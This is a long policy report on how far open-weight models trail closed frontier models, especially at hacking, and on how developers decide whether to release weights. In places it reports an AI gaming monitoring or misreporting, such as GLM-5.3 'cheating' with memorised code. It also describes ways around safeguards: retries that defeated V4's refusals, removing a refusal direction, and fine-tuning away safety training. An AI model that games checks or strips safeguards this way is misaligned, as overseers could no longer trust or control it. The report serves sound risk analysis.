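| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

V4 was 33 to 39 points behind on three benchmarks and no more than seven behind on the other six. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects, object to all three. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest with its statistical model. PortBench, in which a model rewrites small programs in another programming language, is private to CAISI. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. If the equal weighting applied to these nine benchmarks alone, the three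 would carry half the total weight.

The objection to the hacking score is reasonable, because that score was V4's only result in a domain that counts for a fifth of the total. The complaint about PortBench is weaker. Although outsiders can't check a private benchmark, keeping it private stops developers from training on it, and public tasks often end up in training data. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. The hardest tests predictably account for most of the gap, because a mathematics paper on which two models both score 96% can't show which is better.

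Brand and Lambert's broader criticism is about elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and token budget, which makes the comparison fair but may show no model at its best, because developers train their models to work in richer coding tools such as Claude Code. Small choices such as the prompt can also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), with a prompt that Zhipu recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. But better elicitation would raise closed models' scores too, so it might not shrink the gap. Brand thinks open-weight models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks they are further back.

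Other estimates of V4's lag fall between the two extremes or near the lower one. DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that the model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to CFR, an American think tank. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts the gap at 2.2 months. The table lists these estimates alongside the results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and UK AISI's results on hacking.

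| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains, CAISI | 8 months | 6 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | No separate figure | 4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks, UK AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, UK AISI | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |

CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 differ only by subject. Overall, the model was level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but in hacking it was level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Developers can be ahead in one subject and far behind in another. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It scored 93% on one set of mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but 40% on a set of hacking exercises where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. A single figure for how far open-weight models lag hides these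 differences, so a bank worried about break-ins needs the figure for hacking.

Even a careful index that combines many benchmarks can only estimate the lag with a wide margin of error. The research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains such an index, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. It gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, which closed models had passed by November 2025, about five months before K2.6 was released. But the plausible range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, and the top of that range is above Epoch's central score for GPT-5.5, released the same week. Some of that error probably affects all models alike, so the true lag is unlikely to be zero. Still, a change from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is growing.

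### Hacking tasks and "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the fullest public study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in a dangerous skill. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

It first gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge could do 18 of them, eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the other 44 fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months before it. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

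The second test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an agent tries to carry out a whole attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a foothold in the network. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. V4 did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best hacking model even when it was new.

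UK AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This estimate is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models, and V4's lag on the cyber range must have been longer than seven months. UK AISI treats range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track during a long task. The difference matters for forecasting because developers are working hard to improve models on long tasks of every kind, and any progress would carry over to attacks.

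The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. Someone could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help an attacker only if the model sometimes gets past the obstacle that stops it in other runs. UK AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its costs may have differed.

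UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to them. It also did not fine-tune them for hacking, which anyone with the weights can do.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The public reaction suggested that open models' lag had almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that users of Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences, placed it above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text. A week after the launch, and before the weights came out, British and American testers published a much less favourable judgement of its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

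They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns partial credit for stages along the way, from crashing the browser to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives an average of 76% for the top American models. The gap was widest at the last stage. K3 never reached it, so its score was all partial credit, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

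On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had done so before, the two most reliable in six and seven runs out of ten. K3's single success matters despite its low average, because a criminal who can try ten networks needs to succeed only once. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run company's, since it has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a route that its designers put there on purpose. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody gives it a way in.

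K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the filters on. For an attacker, the lag is therefore shorter than the measured lag, because the best closed model may refuse a request that K3 will carry out. V4 occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past these refusals.

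The assessment was quick and does not estimate the lag in months. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run, so K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the others. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the model's general lag at four months or more, most likely six.

### Tests since September 2026

The gap in hacking ability looked smaller again after Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, a model whose release the company had restricted in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On Anthropic's own set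 of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that free models are dangerous. But it has an equal interest in showing that its own models are better, and this comparison does not make Mythos Preview look good. By this measure, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview by about four months. Its lag behind the best closed model was longer, because Mythos Preview was no longer the frontier by then. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where closed models were six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

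The gap was again wider on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios in which an agent has to link several stages of an attack, and that the model completed three of them at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the evaluations used different numbers of scenarios, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

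Irregular also found reason to distrust some high scores. In tests of whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, the model had rebuilt code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, so it may have remembered known flaws rather than discovered them. These scores overstate what the model could do with unfamiliar software, such as a bank's private systems, but remembering popular code would still help an attacker target the many companies that use it.

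By late November, general rankings also showed a wide gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. In July, Kimi K3 had scored 57, only three points behind the leader. Its successor is unlikely to be worse, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, adding tests on which Chinese models do poorly. The new figures show that the best closed models are clearly ahead, but the increase in the gap from three points to 18 does not measure how much ground Chinese developers lost.

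### Preparation time

The lag gives defenders time to prepare before an ability becomes freely available. UK AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Preparation time can be shorter than the capability lag. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, an open-weight model matches it in June, and a hospital's software supplier gets access to the closed model only in March. The lag is five months, but the supplier has only three to find the flaws, write the repairs and get hospitals to install them. A developer can give defenders more time by granting them access before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An open-weight model can also do damage without matching the frontier. For a company with old, poorly defended machines, preparation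 time ends once an open-weight model can break into them, and K3's one success in ten suggests that this has already happened for some.

### Why the next lag may differ

The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model is released, and it grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking in about two months as newer models from four American companies passed it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). When closed models improve faster, a four-month lag can mean a larger difference in ability than a six-month lag did a year earlier. UK AISI could therefore find a shorter lag in 2026 even as CAISI's chart, in Brand and Lambert's reading, showed the gap in ability widening.

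Sudden jumps in capability are hard to forecast. UK AISI warned in July that its figures, which rested on comparisons with closed models up to February, could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Lambert, writing in Interconnects in the spring, did not expect an open-weight Mythos that year because Chinese laboratories lacked the resources to scale up their training. Within months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, without a larger base model. According to its release notes, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the stage in which developers refine how a finished base model performs particular tasks. The developers wrote that its hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected". Defenders extrapolating from earlier lags could hardly have predicted growth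 that surprised the model's own developers.

The American licence rule on remote use of advanced chips may now slow Chinese developers down. VOA reported in December that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. It also cited a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that the company's major releases could come more than a year apart, up from about six months, if it lost all access to overseas computing power. American companies' effort to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also slow Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that this effort would be felt sooner than the chip limits, because it affects post-training, while the chip limits affect the long training runs behind new base models. GLM-5.3's gains all came from post-training.

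It is uncertain how much either measure will add to the lag. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of up to nine months. But Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation, and if that is true, blocking distillation will slow Moonshot less than American companies hope. Zhipu and DeepSeek are also moving to Huawei chips. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions later.

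Neither measure restricts American developers. Meta has already published the weights of Muse Spark Open, and any company with a frontier model could end the lag for that model within hours by publishing its weights.

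## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a mistaken release lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. A developer that mistakenly keeps a model closed can correct this by publishing the weights at any time.

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It published the weights later that year. GPT-2 now looks harmless, so the delay probably prevented very little. The delay also had little downside, since OpenAI could still publish the weights after seeing how people used the smaller versions.

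### What waiting is worth

Suppose that publishing a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for a year, until a better model replaced it, but that there is a 10% chance the model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, in which case publishing it would cause 1,000 units of harm. A developer that publishes at once can expect 120 units of benefit and 100 of harm, a net gain of 20. A developer that first spends two months on tests that always detect the ability, and publishes only if they find nothing, avoids the harm and has a 90% chance of ten months' benefit, for an expected gain of 90.

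The two-month delay is worthwhile only because the tests can change the decision. If they detect the ability half the time, the gain drops to 45. If they detect it less than about 22% of the time, publishing at once is better. A developer that waits without learning anything loses two months of benefit, which is a large loss when newer models overtake a leading one within weeks.

Developers do not know how often their tests would catch a dangerous model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes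 to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could accept that doubt more easily because Opus 4.6 is closed, so the company can tighten its filters later. A developer that insisted on proof of safety would never release a capable model's weights, so the decision also depends on what people would lose if the weights were withheld.

### What openness offers

Many companies that favour openness set out their case in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, eight days after Kimi K3's launch. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

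The signatories argue that a company with its own copy of a model can keep control of its data, adapt the model to its work and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition between developers and hosts lowers prices. Defenders can study attacks with tools as good as the attackers', and outsiders can find faults that a closed developer might miss. Tse and colleagues add that people can fine-tune open-weight models for languages that commercial developers neglect, and run them where internet access is unreliable.

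Safety researchers have a more specific need for weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives examples of what researchers have learned from studying them. A model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity, which anyone with the weights can remove, and refusals are concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. Researchers could discover this only by examining open models. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that such work, together with greater public awareness of what AI can do, makes AI systems less likely to escape human control. The post concedes that open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful systems.

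Scott Alexander makes a political argument for openness in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. People use a closed model on its owner's terms, so if AI becomes central to ordinary life, open weights could determine whether they live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". The argument is serious, and better safeguards on closed models would not address it.

The signatories also have commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Microsoft rents out computers. Some of the benefits are smaller than they sound. Irene Solaiman and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that releasing a model does not by itself make it accessible, since many researchers cannot afford the computing power a large one needs.

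The benefit to defenders is the most disputed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. In a reply published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. One of his worries was that attackers would have a strong advantage in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

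Developers can provide some of these benefits without publishing a model's weights, for example by giving vetted safety researchers and security teams access to the model. But a clinic without a reliable internet connection needs its own copy of the weights, and so does a shop that wants a model no supplier can retire.

### Marginal risk

Developers who publish weights usually argue that their models add little to what people could already do. They rarely claim that the models are harmless. Any risk the models add is called marginal risk, a concept Zhang traces to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Some critics took "marginal" to mean "small". Replying to one of them in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter Kapoor wrote with Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor and his colleagues explained that they meant the added risk, however large, compared with closed models and with older technology such as the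 internet.

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A release is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without it.
2. People who want to do harm can already use search engines, closed models and older open-weight models.
3. If a new model makes them hardly more capable, publishing it causes hardly any extra harm.
4. Keeping the model closed would give up the benefits of openness.
5. So a developer should publish when the benefits outweigh the extra harm.

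The fraudster who writes false refund claims gains almost nothing from one more model that can write a convincing email, but a great deal from one that can find unknown flaws in the shops' payment software if no other free model can do it. The argument is sound in both cases, but it can be applied only when somebody has measured what the alternatives can do. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluators still do not systematically compare models with those alternatives.

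American officials reasoned this way in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on open weights. *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of that report, compared restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring the risks and promoting openness. It noted that if other countries with capable developers did not restrict weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. It also noted that people were making child abuse images with models far smaller than those under review, so a rule aimed at large models would not cover the ones they used. The agency recommended monitoring. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but two years later an open-weight model completed a simulated attack on a company's network.

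Thinking Machines used marginal risk to decide whether to release Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it published in July 2026. It combined its own tests with those of four outside organisations and compared the results with those of existing open-weight models. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful skill easier to use. This matters because a model can add risk without being the most capable, for instance if it runs on a much cheaper machine. The company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk, because models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects were already available to download.

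### The shifting baseline

The main objection is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose that ten releases each raise the risk of a serious attack by 2%, and that a developer may publish any model that adds less than 5%. All ten models pass, but together they raise the risk by about 22%. If every developer had to compare its model with the risk before the first release, the third model would fail, because the total increase would be 6.1%.

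*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can also pass the test by moving in smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk every month, the total risk grows by about 10% a month. At that rate it would more than triple in a year without any company doing anything that looked reckless.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names two baselines for measuring a model's marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies use these baselines inconsistently, so two companies can both report a "low marginal risk" and mean very different things. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they have chosen.

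The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed standard, such as the older baseline, could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. That developer could keep its model closed for years while everyone downloaded an equivalent, and the public would be no safer. The Forum also acknowledges that a moving standard allows what it calls "risk creep".

The risks added by successive releases may not build up to a large total. A test of marginal risk should score near-copies of earlier models close to zero, since a criminal needs only one good hacking model and a second with the same skills adds much less. The objection concerns models that each add something, but even then the baseline can fall between releases. If each release raises the risk by 2% and software companies then repair enough flaws to cut it by 2%, the total after ten releases is almost unchanged.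 Somebody has to check that these repairs are happening, though, which a test of marginal risk does not require.

Alexander expects society to notice the creep without any such check. He argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly to the first small one. In his view, AI will make an anthrax attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and the first deaths would bring a ban. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress fast, so nobody may attempt an attack during the short period when it would serve as a warning while killing relatively few people. Even if an early attack did lead to a ban, the ban could stop the next model but would leave in circulation the one used in the attack and any stronger ones that people had downloaded by then.

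Comparing a model with existing ones helps developers decide whether releasing it would make matters worse. The comparison cannot limit the combined effect of all releases, which no single developer controls. As a partial answer, Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the accumulated changes call for a stricter threshold.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

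That proposal is part of a framework published in November 2026 by Zhipu (Z.AI) and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier in risky subjects. Its thresholds, called red lines and yellow lines, come from a more general framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control.

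A developer considers four things together to judge how close a model is to a threshold. Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software.

- Deployment environment means where the model runs and who supervises it. If it stays on the developer's servers, there are filters and logs. Once people can download it, there may be neither.
- Threat source means who or what could set off the harm, from criminals to an operator's mistake. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like those of an AI company.
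- Enabling capability means what the model can do without its safeguards. The important skills are the bottlenecks, such as turning a known flaw into a working attack, without which the plan fails.
- Societal resilience means how well people can withstand the harm and recover. Here it depends on whether hospitals install repairs promptly and keep backups.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a year when hospitals are well protected and unacceptable in a year when they are less so. The framework has no formula for this and relies on overall judgement, so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same model.

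Tse and colleagues set earlier triggers for open weights than for hosted models, for reasons that follow from the first three dimensions. Publication removes the filters and account bans that would have reduced some of the risk. It gives the model to all four groups at once, including those able to strip out its safeguards for everyone else. The developer must also judge the model by the most a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning, regardless of what the original model refuses to do. A model whose hacking skill would be tolerable behind a company's filters may therefore be too dangerous to publish. Tse and colleagues do not say how much earlier the triggers should be.

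The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk remains acceptable even for versions that other people have modified. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only other people's defences can help.

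One part of this scheme again relies on a shifting baseline, the ability of the best closed models. A release that exceeds them requires the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given ability moves into the lighter category, even though it can do just as much damage to a hospital as before.

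Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it, has a red line but is not among the risks the framework addresses. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their reason is defensible, particularly if outside research on open models makes all models safer. But it seems inconsistent with their caution about misuse, where they do not wait for proof of harm. They also warn that flaws in an open-weight model, including an ability to game monitoring, can spread to everything people build on it, and that a developer cannot force anyone to install a correction. Both problems would make it harder to deal with a model that behaved well in tests and badly in use.

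### Whether a developer can judge its own model

Zhipu had tried something similar three months earlier. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners received access in controlled settings. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

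The two-week delay had some value because it gave the model's partners time to start looking for flaws beyond the 2,436 that Zhipu said its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is very little time for volunteers to repair software and for hospitals to install the new versions. Stronger refusals would not survive fine-tuning, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after publication. The company also announced the length of the delay before it finished its evaluation, which meant it had more or less decided to publish already.

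Tse and colleagues cite this release as a practical example of their approach. Zhipu built the model, chose the tests, judged the results and later helped to write the framework that commends the process. Outsiders have little evidence for checking its decision, though this does not show that the decision was wrong. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues note, and the framework did not commit it to publish one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, two of which, DeepSeek and Mistral, are known for open-weight models.

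Outside checks often come too late to affect the decision to release a model. CAISI published its results on Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July 2026, the month after the model came out. According to NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, the model seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it or bypass its safeguards with prompts. If the results had been bad, Zhipu could not have recalled the weights.

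A developer is well placed to do some of the work that the framework requires, because it knows its model and can fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. But it lacks the information to judge societal resilience, such as how many hospitals are behind on their repairs. It also earns money from the release while other people bear most of the harm, which is a strong reason to have somebody else decide how much risk is acceptable.

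### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and reviews the evidence before each step, rather than making a single choice between closed and open. Thinking Machines describes four kinds of limited access that can come before publication.

| Access | Who gets it | What it is for | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an API | Selected defenders | Finding and repairing weaknesses early | Yes |
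| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks | Yes |
| Study of the model's internal workings | Vetted safety researchers | Learning how its safeguards fail | Yes, if no copies leave its control |
| Monitored use | The public | Seeing how people misuse the model | Yes |
| Published weights | Anyone | The full benefits of openness | No |

The order can vary, and a model need not reach the last row. At each point the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might become safe enough after defenders strengthen their systems. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in this intermediate option. But the service preserves much of the value of openness while still letting the company close an account.

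Monitored use provides weaker evidence than it seems to. A careful criminal who expects the weights next month has good reason to wait for them, so a month with little misuse under monitoring does not show what will happen after publication. Early access for defenders is more valuable, because the software repairs they make remain in place after the weights are published. Thinking Machines also admits that it has not worked out what evidence should allow a model to advance to the next stage or stop it from advancing. Until it does, staff who want to publish can always argue that the evidence is good enough.

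In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that could supply some of those missing rules. Most models would remain freely available. If a frontier model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose identity and security the developer had checked would receive it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they could run experiments but not copy the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to define the thresholds because formal international standards take too long. Chinese officials may also introduce a "tiered governance" system, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

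Letting verified researchers download the weights is the least secure form of restricted access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A single careless or dishonest user can make the weights public. If a model is too dangerous to publish, it is therefore much safer to let researchers use it in a sandbox, where they can't download the weights.

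### When a rival publishes first

Suppose a company is holding back a model because it is good at writing exploits, and a rival publishes the weights of a similar one. The company's staff now have a strong argument for publishing too. In the earlier example, a dangerous model would cause harm worth 1,000. If attackers can already cause 90% of that harm with the rival's model, publishing the company's model adds only 100. Publishing immediately then has an expected gain of 110, against 90 for waiting two months, which reverses the earlier decision.

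The argument depends on how similar the two models are. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights a few weeks before Zhipu's decision on GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two models tied on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Zhipu's tests and K3 scored 32.2%. A developer that looked only at the general ranking would have concluded that GLM-5.3 added nothing beyond K3, even though it was far better at the skill that justified the delay.

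Even an exact match does not remove every risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that accidents, such as bad health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users, whatever rivals have done. It also warns that one company lowering its standards could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time.

A worse problem arises if companies measure marginal risk against releases that have not happened yet. Two developers could each expect the other to publish soon, treat 90% of the harm as inevitable and publish their own models. Both would then have released a dangerous model because its marginal risk seemed small, and neither would have counted most of the harm. A developer should therefore compare its model only with those that people can already download.

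The tiered proposal has the opposite weakness. If its thresholds do not depend on what competitors do, a careful company keeps its model closed while a careless one gains users. This can happen quickly. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 for extra safety tests, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They conclude that developers need a common standard with outside oversight, since OpenAI's comparison with existing models rested on "a moving target".

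Until such a standard exists, the second company can respond without publishing its weights. Attackers now have a capable model, so making defenders wait no longer protects anyone. The company can give many more security teams hosted access the same day, and finish its tests before deciding whether to release the weights.

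## Testing models that anyone can modify

A company that tests a model before publishing its weights has to decide which version to test. Anyone who downloads the finished model can change it, so its behaviour in a test shows little about the version a determined criminal will end up using.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the danger of a release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this test covers only the released version, which an attacker may retrain to comply with those requests.

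OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-120b show how much further training can change a model's test score. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored above their estimate for human experts, which was about 20%. Part of the gain was new skill, but the rest was ability that the released model's refusals had hidden, so anyone who saw only the zero would have badly underestimated the model.

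Removing a model's refusals takes little effort. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current protective training within minutes, using just dozens of examples. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts 7,000 models whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. Many attackers therefore don't need to modify a model themselves.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have a wider "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Refusal tests are therefore most misleading for the largest models, which are the most important to test. Modification can also add ability. According to Casper and colleagues, a little extra training or longer reasoning can raise a model's performance well above the advertised level.

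Publishing one model can make others less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, because those weaknesses are harder to find through a monitored service. Tests of the open-weight model alone would miss this risk.

### Which attacker to assume

Testers instead need to find the most dangerous version that an attacker with realistic resources could make from the weights. An attacker with unlimited money could train a new model from scratch without the release, so a test that sets no limit on resources would not measure the effect of publishing the weights.

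Zhang complains that evaluators often leave these limits unstated, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, a fraudster who wants to break into online shops' payment software may have plenty of time but no experience of writing exploits, while a ransomware gang has the experience and the servers but wants results this month. A model that explains basic techniques could help the fraudster a lot but the gang very little. Zhang wants evaluators to write down the attacker's profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This would make it harder to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

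Choosing a type of test also means making assumptions about the attacker. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, which suits questions about novices. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model do harm, gives better evidence about skilled attackers. Automated question sets are cheaper than either, but someone still has to judge what a real person could do with a model that scores highly.

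No such test can establish how dangerous a model could be made. If the testers fail to build a dangerous version, the result is reassuring only if they had at least as much skill, data and computing power as an attacker would. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal states. Even a good result becomes less reliable over time, because people can apply newer training methods and scaffolds to the same weights.

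### The gpt-oss study

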